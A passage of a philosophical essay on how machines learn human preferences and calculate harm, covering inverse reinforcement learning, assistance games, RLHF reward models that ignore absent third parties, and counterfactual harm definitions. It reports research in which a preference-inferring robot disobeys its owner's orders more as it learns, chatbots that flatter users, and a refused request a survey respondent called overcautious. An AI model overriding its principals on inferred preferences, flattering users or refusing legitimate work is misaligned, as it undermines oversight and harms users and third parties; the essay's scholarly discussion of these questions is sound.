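This assumption works badly for people who give in. The woman in Pettigrew's example offers a visitor her ornament because her family punished her as a child for wanting things. Suppose a machine watches her give away her possessions. It starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that giving is worth 1 more to her than keeping and that it is worth 1 less. She would give 73 percent of the time under the first hypothesis and 27 percent under the second, so each gift multiplies the odds in favor of the first by e, or about 2.7. After five gifts, the machine's odds are about 148 to 1 that she prefers to give her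 things away.

A better model of her psychology would avoid the mistake, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't get such a model from behaviour alone. They divide an account of a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. The account fits if p(R) matches her behaviour. For any reward function whatever, some planner will make it fit. At least three accounts fit the woman with the ornament:

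1. She wants to give things away, and she does what she most wants.
2. She wants to keep them, and she does what she least wants.
3. She doesn't care either way, and gives things away from fixed habit.

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not eliminate the second account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. By this measure the second account is about as simple as the first, since it only adds a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. Crude accounts like these also tend to be simpler than a reasonable one, which credits a person with ordinary desires and weaknesses. The true account of this woman, who would like some things for herself but learned not to act on that, is one of the more complicated ones.

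Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict what she would do in every situation. By contrast, a machine that saw a man hand his money to a robber and failed to detect the gun might infer that he wanted to pay, but it could correct this error by watching him when nobody was threatening him.

Armstrong and Mindermann grant that existing methods can perform well on many well-specified problems, but conclude that designers have to add *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which no observation can supply. It seems to follow that submission can look like willingness, and that a machine can tell them apart only if somebody has built in an assumption about how reluctant people behave. Russell (2019) gives an easier case in *Human Compatible*. When the Go champion Lee Sedol made a losing move against the program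 AlphaGo, it would have been a mistake to infer that he wanted to lose, because we already know that Go players want to win. We may have no such knowledge about a victim who has never refused anything.

### The vase nobody mentioned

People seldom state the preferences that matter most to victims. For example, nobody thinks to tell a household robot not to break the lodger's jaw. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a robot infer such preferences from the state in which it finds its surroundings. In the paper's example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is still intact even though she has been walking around the room for some time. If she did not care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

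The algorithm considers many possible reward functions for Alice. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the things she could have done that would have left the room as it is. It then chooses the reward function that makes the actual state of the room most likely. In small simulations, this led the robot to walk around the vase. In another test, the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. The researchers had to tell the program how the simulated world worked and which of its features might matter.

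The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Simpler rules that penalised changes to the room protected the vase but also kept the robot from picking apples.

The failure is worrying when third parties are involved. Suppose the vase belongs to Alice's tenant and Alice never goes near it. The tenant would mind very much if it broke, but the method models only Alice. A room also reflects only what people managed to bring about. If Alice has always overruled her tenant about the furniture, the arrangement is good evidence of what Alice wants but may be misleading about what the tenant wants.

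### A machine that may be wrong about its owner

In inverse reinforcement learning, the person being watched acts as she normally would. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which researchers now also call an *assistance game*, treats her as a player. Russell describes the basic version in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A human and a robot work towards the same payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises these probabilities as they interact. She may adapt too, for example by exaggerating how she does a task to teach the robot.

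The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept her objections. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and she switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it is better for the robot to let her switch it off.

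Only the owner's objection has this effect. If the plan would also leave a neighbour 20 worse off, these numbers would change only if the owner cares about the neighbour. Researchers have extended the game to several people, but Russell's essay lists how a machine should weigh their interests among the open problems.

A system that learns preferences treats even its owner's objection only as evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues proved that unless the owner is perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can do better for her than one that follows every order, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot disobeyed more as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best by her own preferences. Like Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences, this approach could justify overriding Georgette Malette's refusal of a blood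 transfusion.

Suppose a medical robot can give Malette blood, saline alone or no treatment, and its model of her preferences includes only her chance of survival. Blood gives her the best chance and no treatment gives her the worst. If the robot infers that she values survival, it gives her blood. If it infers from her refusal that she wants to die, it withholds saline too. Her card asked for saline without blood, which is the best choice on this model only if she is completely indifferent to surviving.

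Milli and colleagues prove more generally that their kind of robot will not follow an order that no preferences in its model could explain. They found that leaving something the person cares about out of the model makes the robot less obedient than it should be, while adding irrelevant considerations makes it more obedient. They therefore recommend richer models and think designers should err on the side of obedience for now. That would help a patient whose reasons the designers had thought of. The right the Ontario court recognised was stronger because it did not depend on whether Malette's doctor could understand her reasons.

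A machine can also identify someone's aims without serving them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) changed one line of code in a robot that had been helping a player win a game, and the robot then used the same information about the player's goal to make the player lose.

### A sister whom nobody asked

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that generate text, and developers train these models largely on comparisons. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see several replies to the same request and say which they prefer, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Developers usually do this by fitting a *reward model*, a program that gives each reply a score r such that

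P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

This is the formula for noisy choice again, with replies in place of actions. The preferences it captures are those of the raters.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is tired of sharing his father's care with his sister and wants to stop. Reply A tells him that he has done enough and should put himself first. Reply B asks who will take over his nights. If four out of five people in his position prefer A, the best-fitting model has σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Training therefore favours A. The man takes the advice, and his sister now looks after their father every night.

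To compare her loss with his gain, we can assume that A is worth 1.39 more to him than B and measure her loss on the same scale. These assumptions favor the reward model, because how consistently people choose a reply is a doubtful measure of how much it benefits them.

| What A costs the sister, compared with B | Reward model's score for A over B | Total for brother and sister |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
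| 1 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.39 | −8.61 |

The score stays the same because nothing about the sister goes into calculating it. She would have strongly preferred B, but nobody showed her the replies, and she may never learn about the conversation.

Raters can take the sister into account by thinking about her and choosing B. Some developers have encouraged this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were told to consider whether replies were harmless and honest as well as helpful. But the sister's loss then counts only as much as the raters imagine it and care about it, and they know her only through her brother's account.

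Anderson and colleagues write that effects on other people "remain mostly invisible" when developers optimise for the current user's satisfaction. They cite studies finding that language models endorse users' questionable accounts of a situation much more often than people do, and that flattering models make users less inclined to act kindly towards others. If these findings hold generally, the sister is worse off than if her brother had asked a friend.

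### What people ask for in their own words

Raters might do more for absent people if they could explain what they want from an AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed written answers from 1,500 people in PRISM, a survey covering 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, whatever its task. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached a quarter. About 21 percent asked for safety. Some of them specifically wanted the AI not to help anyone hurt other people, but others were worried about danger to users or to humanity as a whole, so the share thinking of third parties is presumably smaller.

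Only 11 percent of respondents mentioned guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse some requests. Of these respondents, 65 percent wanted guardrails, 23 percent objected to them, and the rest were undecided or had mixed views. Rules meant to protect people can also frustrate someone with a good reason for asking. One person, for example, complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

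Many respondents also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, and some listed things it should never do. Comparisons do not capture these distinctions. The brother might sincerely want chatbots never to encourage people to abandon their relatives, and still prefer reply A on a bad evening. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a rater choosing between two replies can't separate a personal preference from a view about the public good.

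The written answers have weaknesses too. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and half finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes or less, so they probably wrote whatever came to mind first. People may also ask for one thing and choose another. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, the researchers found two in which the user picked the reply with the most factual errors. The sister could have used such a survey to ask that chatbots consider absent relatives, which the comparisons didn't let her do, but she still couldn't have objected to the advice about her own father.

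### Weighing people by how much others care

According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell knows of nobody working on the problem who wants to put a single universal set of human values into a machine. He wants machines to learn the preferences of each person they affect, which means that they need some way of combining them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell starts with two people. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a *caring factor* multiplied by Bob's well-being, and Bob's works the same way:

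U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B
U_B = w_B + C_BA × w_A

A machine that maximises the sum of their utilities therefore maximises

(1 + C_BA) × w_A + (1 + C_AB) × w_B

Each person's well-being counts once for that person, and again to the extent that the other one cares about it.

Suppose Alice is selfish, with a caring factor of 0, and Bob has a factor of 0.5. A robot has 13 units of food to divide between them, and each person's well-being is the square root of what they get. Giving Alice 9 units and Bob 4 produces the highest total utility. Her well-being is then 3 and his is 2, so Bob gets less because he is nicer. Russell accepts results of this kind and observes that Bob may still have the higher utility. In this case, Bob's utility is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and Alice's is 3.

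Russell's further claim that Bob would resist any transfer from Alice to himself seems mistaken. If the robot moved one unit from Alice to Bob, Bob's utility would rise to about 3.65. He would also gain with other figures. When total utility is as high as possible, a very small transfer hardly changes it, so if selfish Alice loses, Bob must gain. Bob would have been content if he had chosen how much to give her, but he has reason to object that the robot has used his kindness to give him less than he would like.

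Negative caring factors are more dangerous. Suppose each of the 101 onlookers from earlier has a factor of −0.01 towards the victim. Her well-being then has a weight of 1 − 101 × 0.01 = −0.01, and a machine maximising the sum would act to make her life worse. Russell calls such preferences *negative altruism*. He cites Harsanyi's argument for excluding them and thinks that designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales". The simplest way is to count every negative factor as zero, which returns the victim's weight to 1 however many people hate her.

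This protects her from malice, but not from onlookers who simply enjoy the spectacle, since their enjoyment may count towards their own well-being. It also leaves positive factors unchanged, so a patient with fifty friends who each have a factor of 0.1 towards her counts six times as much as a patient with none.

Russell thinks negative altruism comes more often from envy and pride than from malice, though the mathematical effect is much the same. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about meeting a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

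Envy is hard to remove when it is mixed with kindness. If Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5 and her envy subtracts 0.3, she behaves like someone who cares with a factor of 0.2 and feels no envy. Neither person has a negative factor overall, so setting negative factors to zero changes nothing. Russell adds that some pride may be essential to self-respect, and that designers should think carefully before ignoring it.

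A machine that weighed everyone equally would also be hard to sell. In one of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home starving, and her robot tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. Russell concludes that robots will need some special loyalty to their owners, perhaps related to the price the owners paid. This may be commercially unavoidable, but it gives less protection to people who can't afford a robot. If the brother has a loyal robot and his sister doesn't, his robot will give her nights less weight than his.

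### Beings who give no feedback

Hens do not rate chatbots or fill in surveys, and one well-known proposal would give them no direct say in what a future machine much more intelligent than people should do. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what human beings would agree that they want if they knew more and had longer to think. In Russell's formula, a hen's well-being would then count only to the extent that people cared about it, without the weight of 1 that each person's well-being gets on its own account.

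In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would consult every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including any future computer programs that can feel. Moret argues mainly by analogy. A machine that consulted only men might still treat women well if well-informed men cared enough about them, but few people would think this good enough. Moret thinks relying on human concern is even riskier for animals, given how people treat them on factory farms.

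The machine would build a detailed model of each animal's mind, without altering the animal itself, and work out what the modelled mind would want if it had more knowledge and time to think. Some evidence for such a model is already available, since inverse reinforcement learning does not require the observed creature to be human. A hen that struggles when someone picks her up gives a fairly clear sign that she objects, but if she has stopped struggling, her behaviour alone would not show whether she is content or has given up.

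Moret admits that nobody knows what an idealised squirrel would want. This is a serious difficulty, because a squirrel able to reflect on its values might have little in common with an ordinary one, and there is no obvious reason to treat its wishes as a guide to what is good for ordinary squirrels. The proposal looks stronger for the desire not to suffer, which would probably survive any amount of reflection. To answer the worry that the machine might adopt the violent preferences of predators, Moret argues that their victims' desire not to suffer would weigh heavily against those preferences. That is probably true in most cases, but the victims' safety would still depend on their preferences outweighing those of the predators.

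If the machine counted the preferences of everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of easily pleased digital minds whose preferences would outweigh everyone else's, much as enough new people could outweigh Ruth's desire to live. Moret therefore proposes that it count only the preferences of those who exist at the time of each decision, adding new beings once they exist.

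Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to carry out the proposal. A machine that set out to benefit digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to recognise that they were suffering. People who object to giving animals this much weight might also resist so strongly that animals ended up worse off than under Yudkowsky's original plan.

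## Definitions of harm that a machine can calculate, 2022 to 2026

A machine that has learned what people want may still treat hurting one person and failing to help another as equally bad. If it maximises expected utility, its choice depends on how well off people are likely to end up, regardless of whether the machine or something else put them there. Since 2022, computer scientists have proposed formulas for harm that distinguish hurting someone from failing to help them. Many of the philosophers' disputes about harm have come up again in the details of these formulas.

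### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment 80 percent of patients survive, so a machine that maximises expected survival would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

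The 20 patients who die after treatment 1 would also have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment.

| Of 100 patients | Survive | Survive only because of the treatment | Die only because of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Treatment 2 saves ten more people from the disease than treatment 1 but kills ten who would have recovered, so the two treatments have the same survival rate. More generally, a machine that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, because it will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

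### Calculating what would have happened

To count the ten, a machine has to estimate what would have happened to patients under a different treatment, which it can't work out from survival rates alone. Richens and colleagues use a *structural causal model*. This is a set of variables, such as the treatment and whether the patient survives, with a rule that sets each variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Here those factors might include the patient's genes.

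Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2. The machine calculates which background factors are likely, given that she died. It then keeps those factors fixed, changes the treatment to none, and applies the rules again. In this example she survives half the time.

Richens and colleagues use such models to put numbers on the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms people who would have been better off without it. They measure harm against a *default action* that the designer chooses, such as giving no treatment. The harm to a patient is

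h = the average of max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

where U(actual) is the utility of what happened, U(default) is the utility of what would have happened under the default, and the average covers whatever the evidence leaves uncertain. Taking the maximum means that a patient who would have done worse under the default counts as 0, so one patient's good luck does not cancel another's harm. *Benefit*, b, is the same formula with the subtraction reversed. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4.

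Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility equals the default action's expected utility plus expected benefit minus expected harm. The difference between benefit and harm is 0.3 for both treatments. Adding the same amount to both harm and benefit leaves expected utility unchanged, so maximising it gives a machine no reason to avoid harm that is matched by an equal benefit.

### Making harm count for more

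Their remedy is to have the machine maximise a *harm-penalised utility*,

V = U − λh

where λ is the machine's *harm aversion*. The machine will now accept an additional unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variation in her return never makes the clever trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. This assistant treats the market's ups and downs as though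 it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving her investment alone. The clever trade can only help her, so an assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm chooses it.

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials to estimate how far different doses reduce symptoms. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm with a 0.2 percent loss in average effect, or cut the harm by 90 percent with a 2 percent loss.

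These results come from a model, and nobody tested the lower doses on patients. Utility in the model was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was no drug. A patient therefore counted as harmed if his symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug. The calculation did not include side effects.

Doctors could train a machine to avoid harm by scoring its results, as raters mark down bad replies when developers train a chatbot. If they scored a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1, the machine would choose treatment 1 without calculating what would have happened to anyone under a different treatment. In a hospital where the treatments worked the other way round, so that treatment 1 was the one that killed, the old scores would still favour it. Richens and colleagues prove that for every fixed way of scoring actions and outcomes, some change in conditions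 will lead the machine to do more harm than it needs to, with no gain in expected utility, provided that the patient's utility depends enough on the outcome. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

### Causes and default levels of utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 does less harm, but they put the figures at 16 and 20 percent of patients instead of 0 and 10. They set out their definition in conference papers in 2022 and extended it in 2026. On their definition, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than both of the following:

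1. an outcome that a different action would have brought about, possibly with some other facts held fixed;
2. a *default utility*, which is a level of well-being chosen for the situation.

The amount of harm is the smaller of those two levels minus the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest amount that any of them gives.

In their example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the waiter's utility is his tip in dollars divided by 100. The customary tip is 20 percent, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash, and the restaurant does not take tips by card. If she leaves all $5, she does not harm the waiter, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she instead has $30, the waiter would prefer to get all of it, but on this definition any tip of $20 or more does him no harm.

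Beckers and colleagues object that the earlier definition uses the wrong test of causation, compares each action with too few alternatives, and has a bad default.

Under the earlier definition, treatment 2 harms only patients who would have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues use *actual causation*, which lets us hold some facts fixed while imagining a different action. This helps when a stranger breaks a man's jaw just before a second attacker can do so. If we hold fixed that the second attacker never hit him, the man would have been unhurt without the stranger's punch, so the stranger caused the injury. In the same way, treatment 2 causes all 20 deaths, including those of patients the disease would have killed later.

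Richens and colleagues can also say that the stranger did harm if they leave the effect of his punch on the second attacker out of the calculation. They admit that this does not always give the right answer. In one of their cases, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob, a captive, to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal equations, but only the thief seems to harm Bob. They conclude that we have to specify which effects we are asking about. That seems right, but it means a designer must make part of the moral judgement before the machine can calculate anything.

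They also argue that actual causation finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy marksman then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different marksman would have shot the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the other marksman did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and as a harm. The same step gave the right answer about the jaw, and it is hard to see from the equations alone why we should take it in one case and not the other.

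The second objection explains the figure of 16 percent. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, whereas Beckers and colleagues compare it with every available action. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, treatment 2 would have cured 16, assuming that the two drugs work independently, so treatment 1 counts as harming those 16. This seems unfair to a doctor who chose the safer drug and could not have known which patients would respond to the other. If a third drug with the same 80 percent cure rate became available, the harm of treatment 1 would rise to 19.2 percent, although its effects on patients would not change.

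### Choosing the default

If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues object that leaving patients untreated would then be preferable to treatment 2, contrary to medical practice. Their conclusion follows if the machine only minimises harm. Under the harm-penalised utility, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so leaving patients untreated scores higher only when λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues think a fairly large λ suits medicine, and in the drug experiment they used values of 10 and 100. If treatment 2 were the only drug available, a machine with either value would leave the patients untreated.

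Richens and colleagues allow other defaults. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the default can be giving treatment 1, and a doctor who treats nobody then harms 30 patients in 100. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of being cured, because effective treatments exist. By their method, a doctor who treats nobody harms 46 patients in 100.

Neither definition determines the default. Richens and colleagues discuss a version of the golf clubs case in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs. They say that if she has no obligation to him, keeping the clubs is the default, so she does him no harm. If she is a shop assistant and he has already paid, handing them over is the default, and keeping them harms him. So we need to know what Bob is entitled to before we can calculate whether Alice harmed him. Raz made the same point about harm in general.

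A default utility can also depend on what a person is used to. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can have surgery, which will probably cure him but might kill him, or medication, which keeps him stable without a cure. If he finds anything short of full health unacceptable, they set the default at full health, and surgery minimises expected harm. If he has grown used to the medication over several years, they set the default at his present condition, and medication minimises expected harm. This is reasonable for a patient who has come to terms with an illness, but more troubling for someone like the woman whose family punished her for wanting things. If her default falls to what she has learned to expect, continued bad treatment can fail to count as harm under this definition.

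### Adding up harm to different people

Beckers and colleagues give several reasons why adding up each person's expected harm can be a misleading way to assess a policy that affects many people. Suppose that two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, but the first harms people at random and the second harms only members of one poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently. People also find it worse to harm one identified person for certain than to give each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

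Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the total whenever the average harm to a listed group exceeds the population's by more than a set amount. The list could include every small group, and even single individuals. If the penalty is large enough, a machine will avoid any policy that triggers it, provided another policy does not. If every policy triggers it, the machine goes back to comparing totals.

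Separating harm from benefit partly protects the victim of the 101 onlookers. If the default is to leave her alone, hurting her does 100 units of harm and 101 units of benefit. With harm aversion λ, the change in the total is 101 − 100(1 + λ), which is negative whenever λ is above 0.01. But the protection depends on the size of the crowd. With λ = 1, more than 200 onlookers would outweigh the harm to her.

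A machine that minimised harm and ignored benefits would protect the victim from a crowd of any size, as long as missing the spectacle did not count as a harm. Beckers and colleagues apply this kind of rule to a case in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and save five patients with his organs. Their default is that everyone stays in their current state of health. They say that killing Billy then harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

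The second half of that verdict is doubtful. If the patients' default is to be ill but alive, dying is worse than that default, and taking Billy's organs would have prevented their deaths. Leaving Billy alone then harms five people under Beckers and colleagues' definition. To avoid this result, we have to set the patients' default at dying of their illnesses, even though the default in the case of the two treatments was a cure. A natural justification is that patients have a claim to an available drug but not to Billy's heart, but this is a judgement about rights.

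Another difficulty is that people's judgments about small risks can seem circular. Norcross argued that most people think one premature death is worse than five million headaches, the headaches are worse than giving five million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that risk is worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that people have two different risks in mind. When people compare the risk with headaches, they think of driving to fetch medicine, which they treat as no risk at all. When they compare it with one death, they think of a poisonous gas and exaggerate the risk. If we weight harms by how likely they seem to people, the judgments are no longer circular.

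Treating small chances as zero may explain people's judgements, but it would be a poor rule for a machine. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves the risk. If the manufacturer treats both chances as zero, the faster speed counts as less harmful, yet over a billion trips it would kill about 1,000 drivers instead of 500. Beckers and colleagues accept that policy-makers will have to weigh how people judge risks against how they ought to.

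### Inferring an AI's estimate of harm from its behaviour

Suppose that a medical AI prescribes treatment 2, and an observer sees only the AI's decisions and their results. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that the observer can work out a range for how often, according to the AI's internal model, the drug kills people who would otherwise have recovered. They assume that each outcome is simply good or bad, and that the AI predicts the effects of its decisions correctly.

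In this case, the AI predicts that 80 percent of patients will survive with treatment 2 and 50 percent without it. It may also calculate that everyone who would have recovered untreated is among the 80 percent, in which case its estimate of the harm is 0. Or it may calculate that all 20 percent of patients whom the drug kills would have recovered, in which case its estimate is 0.2. Its predictions of the survival rates are the same in both cases. If s₁ is the survival rate with treatment and s₀ the rate without, the possible estimates run from

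max{0, s₀ − s₁} to min{s₀, 1 − s₁}

Bellot and colleagues' printed formula appears to contain a mistake. For these figures it gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5, but the harm cannot exceed 0.2, because only 20 percent of treated patients die. The range given earlier comes instead from a step in their proof.

Treatment 1 has the same survival rates and so the same range, although its true harm is 0. An inspector who watched the AI prescribe either drug could not tell whether the AI was treating the drug as safe. But the range narrows as treatments improve. If 99 percent of patients survive, the estimated harm cannot be above 0.01.

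Doctors face the same problem when they read trial results. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and those who would not. The survival rates do not show whether that is true.

### What the utility stands for

All these calculations require a number for how good each outcome is for a person. Beckers and colleagues do not say what the number must measure. Richens and colleagues use this number, U, to represent the preferences of the person affected, whom they call the *user*. Their definition therefore makes harm the amount by which an action leaves the user's preferences less satisfied than the default would have.

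This means the formula counts desires that seem unrelated to the person's own well-being. If a passenger wants the stranger she met on a train to recover, and a medical robot kills him with treatment 2, the formula counts a harm to her as well as to him. It also leaves out anyone whose preferences nobody has entered, such as the sister of the man who asked a chatbot about their father's care.

The penalty on harm can go against a user's preferences. Suppose that another treatment cures 84 percent of patients and kills 16 percent. A patient who cares only about surviving will prefer it to treatment 1. But half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated, so with λ = 1 it scores 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76, and the machine gives him treatment 1 instead. Richens and colleagues point out that people may mind a loss more when their assistant causes it. The penalty matches the preferences of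 a patient who would hate to die of a drug more than of a disease, but it lowers the chance of survival for a patient who does not care which kills him. Beckers and colleagues describe a related dispute about medical treatment, in which Dawid and Senn defend giving a treatment whenever it improves the average outcome, while Mueller and Pearl want harm to count for more than benefit.

Georgette Malette's transfusion shows how much the calculated harm depends on the choice of U. Suppose that she would certainly have died without blood, and that the default is to withhold it. For simplicity, the better outcome is worth 1 and the worse is worth 0.

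| What U measures | Death without blood | Recovery with blood | Harm of the transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The preferences on her card | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Her informed preferences, if these would favour blood | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula can represent the preferences on her card because Richens and colleagues let U depend on the treatment as well as the result. But in their two-treatment example, they assume that patients care only about surviving, and a machine built on that assumption would record her transfusion as a pure benefit.

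Even if we use the preferences on Malette's card, the calculated harm depends on the default action. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. If standard practice is to transfuse an unconscious patient who is bleeding heavily, then transfusion is the default. The transfusion is then compared with itself, so the calculated harm to Malette is 0, although she ranked recovery with blood last.

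In these calculations, a person's refusal is only evidence of what she preferred, and her permission has no weight of its own either. If a biographer quotes a novelist's letters with her permission, though she would prefer that he didn't, he harms her under this definition.

A designer could give refusals weight by subtracting a fixed amount from U whenever the machine overrides one. The machine would then override fewer refusals, but it would still override one if the benefit to the patient were large enough. The Ontario court did not let the benefit of treatment outweigh Malette's refusal.

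## Standards other than preference matching, 2024 to 2026

Some recent proposals are meant to protect a person who objects more firmly than a penalty in a machine's calculations would. One would have AI systems follow norms that people could agree on, instead of preferences. Another would still have them add up people's preferences, but would limit how badly they may treat anyone.

### Norms that people could agree on

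Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against what they call the *preferentist* approach, in which an AI system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible, and many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

They think this fails even for one person. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, in ways that vary with the situation, and sometimes have no overall preference. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect or get used to what they can have. Appealing to informed preferences deals with only some of these changes, because people's values can also change without their becoming better informed. The system then needs a further principle for choosing which preferences to satisfy.

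Adding up many people's preferences can also mix different kinds of preference. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The total may show how much users would enjoy the stories, but not whether the chatbot ought to copy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the copyright holders a veto, which they say Scanlon's contractualism could justify. For judgements about harmful content, developers could choose the raters most directly affected by the harm, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Otherwise, if most raters miss antisemitic tropes, the system will learn to miss them too.

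They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose chatbot, the norms would describe a good assistant, who helps users with their own aims but also respects other people's preferences and values. It might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to hurt someone. If a man says he is tired of sharing his father's care with his sister, a good assistant would probably ask who will take over the nights he covers. This gives the sister some protection even though nobody has measured her preferences.

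Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether a reply meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than whether they would enjoy it. The raters' choices are then evidence of how to apply the standard.

A preferentist can reply that we still have to judge the standard by what people want, because people agree to a rule when they would rather live under it. The paper grants that we could understand the copyright veto as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. It also distinguishes the procedure a machine follows from the standard that makes the results right, much as Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. A preference utilitarian could therefore accept the veto and the role of the good assistant, and still hold that they are worth having only because they satisfy preferences.

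This is a good reply, but the two justifications can lead to different conclusions about the veto. A preference utilitarian should keep it only while it satisfies more preferences than it frustrates, so enough new readers could justify abolishing it. If the veto is instead justified by respect for the copyright holder's claim, the number of readers makes no difference. The contractualist then has to explain why the holder's claim deserves a veto and the readers' wish for free stories does not.

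Companies already publish rules of conduct for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, lists harm to third parties and whether consent was given among the things to weigh. Asking about consent helps to distinguish harm to oneself from harm to others. The brother can consent to a risk to his own savings but not to extra nights on his sister's behalf. Yet if consent is only one thing to weigh, other considerations can outweigh its absence, which gives people less protection than Georgette Malette's legal right to refuse blood.

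### Limits on how badly the sum may treat someone

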